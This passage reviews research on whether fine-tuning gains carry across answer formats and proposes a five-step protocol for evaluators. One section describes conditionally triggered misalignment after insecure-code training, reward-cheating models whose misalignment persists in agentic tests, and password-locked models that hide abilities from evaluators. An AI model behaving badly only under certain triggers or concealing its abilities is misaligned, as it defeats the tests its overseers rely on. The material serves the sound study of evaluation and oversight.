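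Later work found similar losses in other models, mostly when models trained to classify text had to write it. Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining. Training on classification lowered the scores for writing summaries and questions by 61.4% on average, while training on writing left classification scores unchanged. But before fine-tuning, the models classified no better than chance, so they had no classification ability to lose. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, found that Llama-2-7B models trained to classify clearly stuck to the trained form when they had to write. The effect was less pronounced in other combinations of tasks.

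A model can solve a problem and still miss the requested format. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning raised mathematics accuracy from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the models stopped following formatting instructions. One found the right remainder of a polynomial and wrote it with a capital R, although the prompt required lowercase. When the researchers gave the fine-tuned model's response to the original model as extra context, the original model could use the better mathematics and still follow the instructions. The gain was therefore available in other formats once the original model rewrote the response.

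The answer format can't explain every loss of accuracy. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game in which the player combines the values of four cards to make 24. They then tested it under a changed rule that gave the jack, queen and king new values. The model had finished learning the answer format by checkpoint 50 (checkpoints are saved stages of training). Its accuracy under the changed rule kept rising until about checkpoint 140 and then fell, while its accuracy under the trained rule continued to improve. Because the fall came long after the model had learned the format, it needs another cause, such as overfitting to the trained rule.

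Restoring the layout used in training doesn't always help. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), Qwen3-14B scored 64.7% on questions without documents after training with irrelevant documents in the prompt, but 58.4% after training with eight relevant ones. When eight irrelevant documents were added to the test prompts, the model trained with relevant documents still scored only 58.2%. It may have learned to look answers up instead of remembering them. If so, changing the layout wouldn't fix the problem.

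### RL strengthens formatting features first

When an RL reward requires a wrapper, every successful response contains it, so training reinforces the wrapper even though the model has no target answer to copy. Du and colleagues, whose short RL run mostly taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to use the required wrapper, used a sparse autoencoder to examine what changed inside the model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers can then label each feature by the text on which it is most active.

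Du and colleagues trained one autoencoder on activity from the starting model and all the RL checkpoints together, because separately trained autoencoders produce different dictionaries, whose features can't be compared. Of its 12,288 features, only about ten changed substantially over 600 steps of RL training. The features that grew stronger were active on arithmetic signs, mathematical typesetting, paragraph breaks and the beginnings of new solution steps, while those that grew weaker were more often active on the people, objects and units in the problem. About 86% of the total strengthening took place in the first 50 training steps.

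To find out whether these features caused the higher score, the researchers added the strengthened ones to the starting model's activity without training it.

| Model | Correct and in the wrapper | Correct in any form | Uses the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model with added features | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Adding the features reproduced the effect of the short RL run. The differences in the middle column could be due to chance, so neither change clearly made the model better at mathematics.

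After RL on GSM8K, the model's accuracy on the harder MATH-500 rose by 13 points when answers had to be in the wrapper used in training, and by 3 points when they didn't. Most of the gain on MATH-500 came from learning to use the wrapper, so improvement on a new subject is weak evidence of better reasoning if the answer format stays the same.

Du and colleagues also identified features that the model needs for arithmetic. Removing them lowered the RL model's GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% in one test, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than a point. Strengthening the arithmetic features in the starting model recovered, at best, only about 6 of the 34 points gained through RL. These features stayed active throughout the RL model's response but faded in the starting model's. Researchers seem able to produce the formatting, but not sustained calculation, by adjusting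 the starting model's features.

Worked examples in the prompt could produce much of the gain from RL. On GSM8K, they raised the starting model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the 76.0% that the RL-trained model reached without examples. On MATH-500, they recovered 9 of the 25 points gained through RL, so RL must have added something there that the examples did not supply.

Some of the features labeled "formatting" may not be purely about format, because writing more arithmetic signs may be part of reasoning better. The autoencoder also left about half of the variation in the model's activity unexplained, and the tests of cause and effect gave clear results only for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

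### The trained form can include whether the model reasons

Many recent models write out their reasoning between special markers before they answer. Developers often fine-tune them on data that contains only questions and answers, which teaches them to skip the reasoning. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on chemistry answers that had short explanations but no marked reasoning. They then counted valid traces, meaning reasoning that is complete, not empty and separate from the answer.

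In Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, the share of valid traces on new chemistry questions fell to 0% while accuracy rose to 50–57%, so an evaluator who looked only at chemistry scores would have seen a success.

The habit also spread to mathematics. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B still wrote a valid trace for 60% of the problems and got 98% of those right, but its overall accuracy was 80%, so it solved only about 53% of the rest (0.6 × 98 + 0.4 × 53 = 80). The model could still reason well but did so less often. Restoring the traces might not raise overall accuracy to 98%, because the problems without valid traces may have been harder.

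A small formatting detail in the training data affected whether some models kept writing reasoning traces. Examples without reasoning could either contain an empty pair of markers or omit the markers. Llama-R1-8B wrote valid traces on every GSM8K problem after training with empty markers, but on only 58% after training without them. Leaving the markers out worked better for Qwen3-8B. Nemotron-7B kept almost all its GSM8K traces either way, so a model that stops writing traces on chemistry problems doesn't always stop on other problems.

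Twist and colleagues also kept the empty markers in the data but excluded them from the training objective, so that training did not reward the model for leaving its reasoning blank. This preserved most valid traces on GSM8K in Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B. It worked less well in Olmo-3-7B, whose failures were mostly unfinished reasoning.

A model can also keep reasoning but adopt a style that suits it badly. Qwen models trained on Llama-8B's replies to ordinary chat requests can lose much of their accuracy on difficult mathematics while keeping most of it on MMLU, where a single letter is enough to answer. Imitating a weaker model can't fully explain the loss, because training on replies from much stronger models can do similar damage. A small amount of training on chat replies the model wrote before this fine-tuning usually restores most of the lost accuracy, even though those replies are unrelated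 to the mathematics tests. Starting a response with a little of the original model's text also helps. That text might give away part of the solution, but it helps Llama models much less, which suggests that giving away the solution isn't the only reason it works.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compared two versions of the same training responses, one rewritten by GPT-4.1 and one by Qwen3.5-4B, the model being trained. Qwen3.5-4B kept more of its accuracy on GPQA's science questions when it was trained on its own rewrites. It also picked up less of the trait the training was meant to teach, so it may have kept more accuracy partly because it learned less.

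That trade-off can be avoided. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues had a stronger model and the model being trained take turns writing each solution, to keep the style close to the trained model's own. Training on these solutions improved results on a set of programming problems by 11.25%, while training on solutions from the stronger model alone lowered them by 3.25%.

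This explanation predicts that a model that has stopped reasoning, or reasons in an unfamiliar style, will do worst on problems that take many steps. The explanation would be weaker if accuracy fell equally on quick and long problems, or if restoring the model's usual reasoning made no difference.

### The skill may not reach other outputs

A model could also follow the requested format, reason as before and still show no gain. In *OraclePhys* (2026), an engineering study, researchers trained copies of a model on identical descriptions of buildings but asked each copy for a different output. One copy learned to judge whether a building complied with requirements more accurately than always guessing the most common answer would, but it ranked the building's storeys only as well as the starting model did. Copies trained to rank the storeys, name the critical storey or give a value for each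 storey were about equally good at identifying the critical one, so a skill can carry over to several outputs when the training target contains the information they need.

Another copy was trained on the same rankings in shuffled order, which taught it the form of the answers but not their content. It improved very little over the starting model, so the other copies' gains in this task must have come from the content of their answers.

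In the compliance result, the model may have learned a shortcut to the verdict that contains nothing about individual storeys, or it may have learned about the storeys without learning to express this in a ranking. The same uncertainty applies to Steyvers and colleagues' confidence experiments, where joint training suggested limited sharing between ratings and comparisons. For Qwen on the flight task, Tsvilodub and colleagues' probes suggest that at least part of the problem was expressing information the model already had.

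The gains from training on several question forms are consistent with both explanations. The model could have learned to use one skill in every form, or it could have learned a separate skill for each.

### What a few examples in the new format should do

Abilities hidden by further training can return quickly. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), a model learned one set of facts, and its accuracy on them fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on a second set. Brief retraining on half of the old data brought accuracy back to between 96% and nearly 100%. If the model had lost the facts, it would have relearned far fewer of them from that retraining.

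In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) propose that when all the new answers lie in one part of the vocabulary, early updates push the model's internal states for every fact towards that part. This makes the old answers hard to reach but preserves the differences between the old facts. The researchers tested this in OLMo 2 1B by removing the strongest direction from the change that training made to each weight matrix. Most of the old facts came back, while removing a random direction had no effect. They studied facts, not answer formats, but a training set whose answers are all letters, or all "True" and "False", is also concentrated in one part of the vocabulary.

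Quick recovery is possible only for a limited time. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a small model on English and French and then on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before step 100, but its internal representation of French began to decay only later. It recovered at once if they reintroduced French before this decay, but relearned it much less well afterwards.

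They attribute the slow decay to random variation in the training updates. To test this, they varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Updates that point the same way move a weight in proportion to learning rate × steps, while random updates partly cancel and move it in proportion to learning rate × √steps. If consistent updates suppress an output and random ones erode the knowledge behind it, cutting the learning rate to a third should make suppression take 3 times as long and decay 9 times as long. Experiments on an artificial language matched this prediction. The explanation also fits the finding of Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, that a smaller learning rate greatly reduces the damage to a model's other abilities. In two small coding models, however, Luo and colleagues saw separate stages of suppression and decay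 only in some cases.

Any model may improve after seeing a few examples in a new format, so the starting model and the fine-tuned model should get the same examples. The gain has carried over only if the fine-tuned model then scores higher than the starting model; returning to its own level before fine-tuning isn't enough.

| Why the gain stayed in one format | Expected result of a few examples in the new format |
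|---|---|
| The model fixed on the trained form but also learned the content | Quick recovery, with the fine-tuned model ahead |
| RL strengthened only the layout | Both models do equally well, because there was no other gain to recover |
| The model stopped reasoning or changed its style | Quick recovery if the examples include reasoning in its original style, but little if they contain only answers |
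| The model has the information but can't express it in the new format | Quick recovery, with the fine-tuned model ahead |
| The model learned a separate routine for the trained format | No quick recovery, because it has to learn the new task almost from the beginning |

Slow recovery is therefore the main sign of a separate routine, but only if the fine-tuning was short. After long training, a model that once had a general skill may recover just as slowly because it has gradually lost that skill.

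## Can format mismatch mislead tests of unlearning, misalignment and hidden ability?

A fine-tuned model may have dangerous knowledge, a harmful tendency or a dangerous ability that appears only in a format the evaluator didn't test. A low score can then lead the evaluator to conclude wrongly that developers have removed the knowledge, that training has not made the model harmful, or that the model lacks the ability.

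### Testing whether removed knowledge returns

Unlearning is fine-tuning that aims to remove particular knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. Evaluators often test it with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. A model that scores near 25%, the level expected from guessing, may still have hidden knowledge that can return quickly, so evaluators briefly retrain it and test it again. If the score jumps back, they usually conclude the unlearning was shallow.

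In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), Feng, Xu and colleagues, including researchers at UK AISI, found that this conclusion can depend on how the evaluator reads the answer. They scored retrained models on the biology questions both by the most probable letter and by the most probable answer text. For the second score, they divided each text's log probability by its number of tokens so that long answers weren't penalized for their length.

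The retrained models tended to recover their accuracy from before unlearning when tested by answer letter, but not when tested by answer text. The difference was clearest for models unlearned with NPO, a method that pushes a model away from its original answers. Unlearning could therefore appear to have failed or succeeded in the same retrained model, depending on the answer format.

Retraining also tended to restore the knowledge with fewer examples when its format matched that of the unlearning. Feng and colleagues found this by taking one model that had unlearned from multiple-choice questions and another that had unlearned from ordinary text, and retraining each in both formats. An evaluator who doesn't know which format the developers used might retrain in the other one, see little recovery and wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone.

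### When the test supplies the knowledge

A score that recovers after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the knowledge survived either, because the fine-tuning can teach the model how to answer the test questions. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on multiple-choice questions about invented authors, then tested it on questions about other invented authors. Phi-1.5 was released before these authors were invented, so it couldn't have already learned about them. Its accuracy on the second group still rose significantly, which means the questions contain patterns a model can learn without knowing the facts.

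Some evaluators leave the model unchanged and put an optimised string of text before each question. With such a string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% on the biology questions when answering by letter, but 26.3% when its written text was checked by Feng and colleagues, who suggest that the string may carry answers into the model. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits. Choosing one of four options takes 2 bits, so getting 55% of 1,300 questions right takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. The answers would therefore fit, but the evaluators optimised the string on fewer than ten questions, so it is unlikely to have held the answers to all the others.

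Feng and colleagues propose two principles for these tests:

- **Minimal information injection:** a test should add as little new information to the model as possible.
- **Downstream task awareness:** a test should cover the ways in which people will actually use the model.

They also recommend reporting how much of the knowledge targeted for removal remains in each answer format, which would give one row of a transfer table.

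### Forgetting in one format

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Two of them, NPO and RMU, looked equally effective on multiple choice. The model answered 28% of the WMDP biology questions correctly after NPO and 27% after RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activity on the unwanted subject. The models then wrote their own answers, and a classifier judged whether each one implied the correct answer. The original model passed on 70% of the questions, the RMU model on 16% and the NPO model on 2%.

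NPO seems more thorough by this measure, but part of the difference probably comes from damage to the model. In one example, the NPO model answered a question by repeating "@nate". It also scored 46% on MMLU, compared with 60% for the RMU model, so it had lost more of the knowledge it was supposed to keep. The same damage may explain why the NPO models in Feng and colleagues' experiment did not recover when scored by answer text, since a model that can't write sensible answers will fail a written test whatever it knows.

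The opposite mismatch leaves knowledge easy to retrieve in other formats. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, trained models to refuse questions about famous people. The probability of the correct answer fell by 58% for direct questions, 34% for fill-in-the-blank questions and 5% for multiple choice. The 5% shows that the unlearning hardly affected multiple choice, since if a model fell from 90% to the 25% expected from guessing, the reduction would be 72%.

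Ye and colleagues found a similar gap for a method that makes the facts themselves less probable. The reduction was 49% for fill-in-the-blank questions and 20% for multiple choice. They explain that such training can stop a model from writing "1947" as Stephen King's year of birth without changing how likely it is to answer "A" when A stands for 1947.

Multiple-choice questions don't always show the most surviving knowledge after unlearning. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, a 2026 evaluation of claim-level unlearning, found that forgetting looked stronger on true/false questions than on either multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank questions.

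### Misalignment that depends on the wrapper

Format can hide harmful behaviour as well as knowledge. Betley and colleagues (2025; later version in *Nature*, 2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, including dangerous medical advice, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. In GPT-4o, the share of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts resembled the coding tasks used in training (recounted in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

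An ordinary test would still have revealed the problem at 20%, but Dubiński and colleagues showed that it can disappear from ordinary tests. They mixed the insecure code with harmless chat, as might happen when a few bad examples slip into a large training set. They asked eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

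| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Ordinary format | Python string |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The two columns differ only in the wrapper around the questions. GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers when answering as Python strings, so the wrapper doesn't cause the behaviour by itself. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training on insecure code both shifts the model's general behaviour and ties bad behaviour to features of the training prompts. Training on harmless data may then correct the general shift but leave much of the bad behaviour tied to those features.

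The order of training also matters. When GPT-4o was trained on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 harmless examples, its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.41%, even when it wrote its answers as Python strings. That was about ten times the rate in the ordinary format, but both were very low.

Returning to the training context doesn't always reveal misalignment. In another dataset, users asked for the insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. GPT-4.1 trained on this data gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned a class and a legitimate purpose. For GPT-4o trained on the same data, the rate was 0.3% with that prompt and 0.4% with a code template.

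A question's topic can also trigger misalignment. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained Llama-3-8B on harmless examples in which choosing by sex is normal, such as breeding farm animals. The model then gave misaligned answers to 51.1% of questions about gender equality, up from 3.4%, but to only 1.8% of a standard set of misalignment questions. Asking that standard set in many formats might still have missed the problem.

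Test results can also differ between chat and agentic tasks. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and others (2025) gave safety training to models that had learned to cheat for reward. Misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the models acted as agents.

### Failing to bring out a known ability

Evaluators also fine-tune models to look for abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal, a process called elicitation. If the score stays low, the model may lack the ability, or the fine-tuning may have failed to bring it out. Evaluators can check how often fine-tuning fails in this way by trying it on an ability the model is known to have.

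In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned the models without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, where the answer is one letter, recovery took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a whole solution gives the model more information than a letter does and is harder to memorise. An evaluator who tried only a few dozen multiple-choice examples could therefore miss an ability that fine-tuning on one full written solution would have revealed.

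Prompt layout can matter even after fine-tuning. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI chat model, can play chess, but between about 5% and just over 25% of its moves are illegal, depending on the prompt. Fine-tuning on the same games removes most of the differences between prompts that give the game so far as one block of standard notation. But the fine-tuned model still makes more illegal moves when each move comes in a separate chat message. An evaluator who tried only separate messages would underestimate how well the model can play.

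Despite that failure, fine-tuning might still bring out the ability in the second layout with more training, or with a method that adjusts more of the model's parameters. The effect may also be unusually strong in chess, because GPT-3.5 was probably trained on a huge number of games in standard notation.

The choice of labels can have a similar effect. GPT-4o-mini can tell positive tweets from negative ones if the prompt asks it to. With a vague prompt that only asks for an evaluation, it can learn the task from 256 labelled tweets, whether the labels are "Positive" and "Negative", 1 and 0, the same digits reversed, or "Horizontal" and "Vertical". It can then classify French tweets with any of these labels. But when the prompt asks for the opposite of its evaluation, only copies trained with one of the first two pairs ever succeed. The model could recognise sentiment before training, so the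 other copies' failure can't mean that it lacks that ability. The failure does show that a good score with the trained prompt doesn't guarantee that the model can use the skill flexibly.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

To show that a model has an ability, an evaluator needs only one fair test in which the model uses it. To show that it lacks the ability, the evaluator has to rule out every reasonable way of asking. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model still has some dangerous knowledge. In this invented example, a test in one format gives a high score 40% of the time if the knowledge is there and 5% of the time if it isn't. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the model has the knowledge after each result:

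- after a high score: (0.5 × 0.40) ÷ (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 89%
- after a low score: (0.5 × 0.60) ÷ (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 39%

The high score is almost conclusive, but the low score lowers the estimate only from 50% to 39%. A low score in one format is therefore weak evidence that an ability or tendency is absent.

A high score is strong evidence of knowledge only if models without that knowledge rarely get one. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. Three language models that saw the options but not the questions scored between 50% and 55%. A model may therefore score 46% without knowing any biology.

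O'Brien and colleagues also show how an evaluator can gather stronger evidence that a model lacks knowledge. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, filtering text about dangerous biology out of the training data for some of them. After they removed the questions that all three language models had answered from the options alone, one filtered model scored 33.9% and the unfiltered model 43.6%. The filter might also have removed many multiple-choice questions, leaving the filtered model less used to the format. To check, they fine-tuned both models on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents that had passed the same filter. Both scores rose by about two points and the gap hardly changed, so unfamiliarity with the format can't explain it. The filtered models also scored no better than chance when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer texts without showing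 the options. Together, these results make it much more likely that the filtered models lack the knowledge than either multiple-choice score could alone.

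## How should an evaluator test whether a gain depends on format?

O'Brien and colleagues gave both models the same practice before comparing them, and this control also works for a gain from fine-tuning. It is the last of five steps for testing whether the gain depends on format. The first three steps need only testing and scoring. The last two need extra training runs, so they are worth doing mainly when the gain remains after the first three.

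### Step 1: Test both models in at least three formats

The evaluator tests the starting model and the fine-tuned model on the same questions, in the trained format and at least two others. With only one other format, a missing gain is hard to interpret, because that format may be badly worded or too hard for both models. Changing different parts of the format also helps. If training taught a model to put a letter in a box, one test could ask for the letter in a sentence, which changes only the wrapper, and another could ask for the answer in free text, which changes the response type.

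The questions have to be the same in every format, because otherwise one format might have harder ones. If a question makes no sense without its answer options, the evaluator should therefore leave it out of every format. The evaluator should also choose the formats before seeing any results, since among many formats a few will show no gain by chance.

A difference between models can nearly disappear when the answer format changes. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 base models trained before or after November 2023, adjusting for training compute. When the models had to pick a letter on ARC-Challenge, the newer ones led by 12.0 points. When the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer texts instead, the lead was 0.1 points. On MMLU, the lead was 6.8 points with letters and 0.8 with answer texts.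 The newer models were better at multiple choice, but the results give little reason to think they knew more.

If users will need several formats, the evaluator can also report how many questions the model gets right in all of them, as pass^4 does.

### A comparison that changes two things

Each cell of a transfer table compares the starting model with the fine-tuned model in the same test format. If their scores came from different formats, the difference would mix the effect of training with the effect of the format.

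Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their chance of answering a multiple-choice question correctly. The models wrote their predictions as numbers before training, but after training the researchers used a linear probe to read the predictions from the models' internal activity. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual accuracy.

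| | Written number | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.04 | not measured |
| After training | not possible | 0.73 |

Yax and colleagues acknowledge that both the training and the format changed. They explain that they used the written number as the baseline because an untrained probe gives arbitrary results. Their main question was what the trained predictions depend on, and their answer doesn't rely on this comparison. But the rise from 0.04 to 0.73 doesn't measure what fine-tuning achieved.

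Fitting a probe to the starting models would fill the empty cell in the top row, and the result might be well above 0.04. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, fitted probes to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, before fine-tuning. The main probe separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.805, while the model's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.554. Part of the rise in the ten models could therefore come from using a probe. The other empty cell can't be filled, because training the models only for the probe left them unable to answer questions in words.

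### Step 2: Measure the starting model at its best

A poor prompt can make the starting model look much weaker than it is, as it did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The evaluator should therefore give the starting model a clear prompt, a few worked examples in the test format and the settings its developers recommend.

Evaluation settings can change a model's measured accuracy. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine reasoning models on mathematics. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, moved accuracy by up to 15 points. Changing top_p, which limits the choice to the more likely words, moved it by up to 8 points. They recommend using the best values for each model. They also found that developers had tested their own models with limits on response length ranging from 3,000 to 32,768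 tokens. A starting model that tends to write long solutions could lose many points under the shorter limit.

The evaluator has to search equally hard for a good prompt for each model. One way is to try the same ten prompts on both models, use a separate set of questions to choose the best prompt for each, and then run the real test once with those prompts. Choosing prompts on the test questions would favour those that scored well by chance, and this bias would be larger for a model with more prompts to choose from.

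The evaluator should also give both models the same number of attempts. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that some papers allow the RL model many attempts at each problem and the starting model only one or a few. The reported gain then partly measures the extra attempts.

### Step 3: Report how often an answer could be read

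Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model gave more correct answers or just more answers. Tu and colleagues counted both correct answers and total answers on factual questions, comparing ordinary instruction-following models with RL-trained reasoning models from the same families.

| Family | Questions without a readable answer | Accuracy on questions that both answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1,136 → 103 | 12.5% → 10.0% |
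| Qwen2.5 32B | 2,492 → 63 | 17.4% → 17.1% |
| DeepSeek | 480 → 81 | 27.5% → 34.6% |

In the two Qwen2.5 families, the RL-trained models answered many more questions but were no more accurate on the ones that both models answered. Their total scores could still rise, because some of the extra answers would be correct even if most were wrong. In the DeepSeek family, accuracy also rose on the shared questions, so answering more often can't explain the whole gain.

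The evaluator should separately count answers the extractor missed, responses that hit the length limit or got stuck repeating themselves, and refusals. Refusing can be the right decision, and a model that has stopped refusing may only have started guessing.

The evaluator should next rescore the stored responses with a second answer extractor that recognizes the ways both the original and fine-tuned models state their answers. This takes little compute, and the part of the gain that disappears is the part due to format. Where the two extractors disagree, a person should read a sample of the responses without knowing which model wrote them.

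### Step 4: Train a control on the format without the content

Rescoring can't detect every gain from practice with a format. For example, training might teach a model to use more of a confidence scale without teaching it which answers are likely to be correct. To check for such gains, the evaluator trains another copy of the starting model on data with the same form but no useful content.

Cacioli tested this by shuffling the training targets. Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. One copy of the model learned to write its most common answer to each question, followed by the target confidence. A control copy trained on the same answers and confidence numbers, but with the numbers randomly reassigned among the questions. It could learn how to write a confidence and how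 common each number was, but not which questions called for high or low confidence.

| Gemma 3 4B | AUC on 1,000 new trivia questions |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.554 |
| Trained with real targets | 0.774 |
| Trained with shuffled targets | 0.501 |

The starting model gave almost every answer very high confidence, so it might have improved just by learning to use low numbers too. The control rules this out, because that model was trained on shuffled targets with just as many low numbers and its AUC was no better than chance. The gain must come from training on confidence targets that match the answers.

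This experiment trained one small model once, and it was a second attempt. In the version Cacioli planned in advance, the training set included only questions whose most common answer was correct. Nearly all the targets were therefore high, and the AUC fell to 0.509 even with real targets. A shuffled control is useful only when the targets vary, and shuffling numbers that are almost all 95% would leave most of them unchanged.

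The evaluator also has to check that the control, the copy trained on shuffled targets, learned the format. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4% with real targets but was 56.1% with shuffled ones. This gap doesn't clearly show that the content of the targets mattered, because the extractor could read 470 of the 498 responses from the copy trained on real targets and only 66 from the control. The control's 56.1% is 37 correct answers out of those 66, and it drops to about 7% if unreadable answers count as wrong. As Cacioli acknowledges, the two copies are not fully comparable here, and the gain on MMLU may come from a clearer answer layout.

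Other kinds of fine-tuning need other controls. The evaluator can shuffle the answers in SFT on questions with fixed answers, or reward only the format in RL. Neither control isolates the effect of format perfectly. Shuffled answers teach the model false statements, which may lower its accuracy and make the format seem less helpful than it is. A format-only reward doesn't teach false statements, but it can change how the model solves problems, as when it made Qwen2.5-Math-7B write more code.

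### Step 5: Give both models the same practice

The fine-tuned model has usually had more practice with the test format than the starting model. The evaluator can even this out by briefly fine-tuning both models on the same examples in that format, then testing them again. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage and the organisers responded by letting everyone train at altitude.

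The practice set had about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Before training on it, the newer models led the older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Afterwards, the lead was about half a point on each and could have been due to chance. On the multiple-choice version of ARC-Challenge, the lead fell from 12.0 points to 1.4.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested whether equal practice can cancel an advantage from earlier practice. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the practice data, which put them 8.6 points ahead of the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points ahead on GSM8K. They then trained both groups on the same data, and the lead shrank to 0.6 points on each test.

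Practice can also let a model show knowledge that it couldn't show before. Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025), in *Fine-Tune on the Format First*, tested OLMo-1B, a small base model, on the easier ARC questions. It scored 24.7% when it had to give a letter, about the same as guessing, but 46.1% when they compared the probabilities it assigned to the answer texts. After practice on 32,000 multiple-choice questions from other datasets, it scored 57.9% with letters. The first score was therefore almost useless as a measure of how much science the model knew.

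Large practice sets are often unavailable, and the choice of examples can affect the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, use RL instead, in two stages:

1. The model trains on a single problem with a known answer, which teaches it what kind of response the test needs.
2. It then trains on the test questions without their answers. For each question, it writes 32 responses, and those that agree with the most common answer earn the reward.

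They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to models that other developers had fine-tuned from it. In the scores those developers reported, the fine-tuned models led by 27 points on average. After practice, the lead almost disappeared. A version of Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern.

| Test | Before practice: starting model, RL model | After practice: starting model, RL model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
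| MATH-500 | 0.6%, 50.0% | 40.5%, 46.3% | 49.4 → 5.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.1%, 14.7% | 9.6%, 12.5% | 14.6 → 2.9 |

Some of this change may come from differences in test setup, since the scores before practice are from the developers' paper, while Wang and Heckel measured the scores after practice. The RL model scored lower after practice on both tests, which could mean that the new setup was harder or that the practice did some harm. Even so, the starting model's score of 0.6% can't have been a fair measure of its mathematical ability if light practice raised it to 40.5%.

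Versions of Qwen2.5-Math that had learned from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept their lead after practice. Because the method doesn't make all models equal, it is more informative when a lead does disappear.

An evaluator should report results from both before and after every model is given the same fine-tuning for a benchmark. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks. The average agreement between the rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76 (1 means identical) when every model was first fine-tuned for each benchmark. They describe the results after fine-tuning as a measure of a model's potential, and those before it as a measure of how ready the model is for use. A user who won't fine-tune the model needs the results from before fine-tuning.

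### Does practice teach only the format?

Practice can erase a real gain if it also teaches the subject. Suppose fine-tuning taught a model new mathematics. Training the starting model on 600,000 mathematics problems could teach it much of the same mathematics, which would close the gap between the two models even though the original gain had nothing to do with format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues created a lead and then removed it, but their experiment can't rule out this problem, because the same data would remove the lead whether it had taught the models the format or the subject.

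The objection is weaker for their MMLU result. According to Wang and Heckel, the practice questions for MMLU mostly test reading comprehension, while MMLU tests general knowledge. Also, if the newer models knew more, it is hard to see why they led by only 0.8 points when the researchers compared answer texts.

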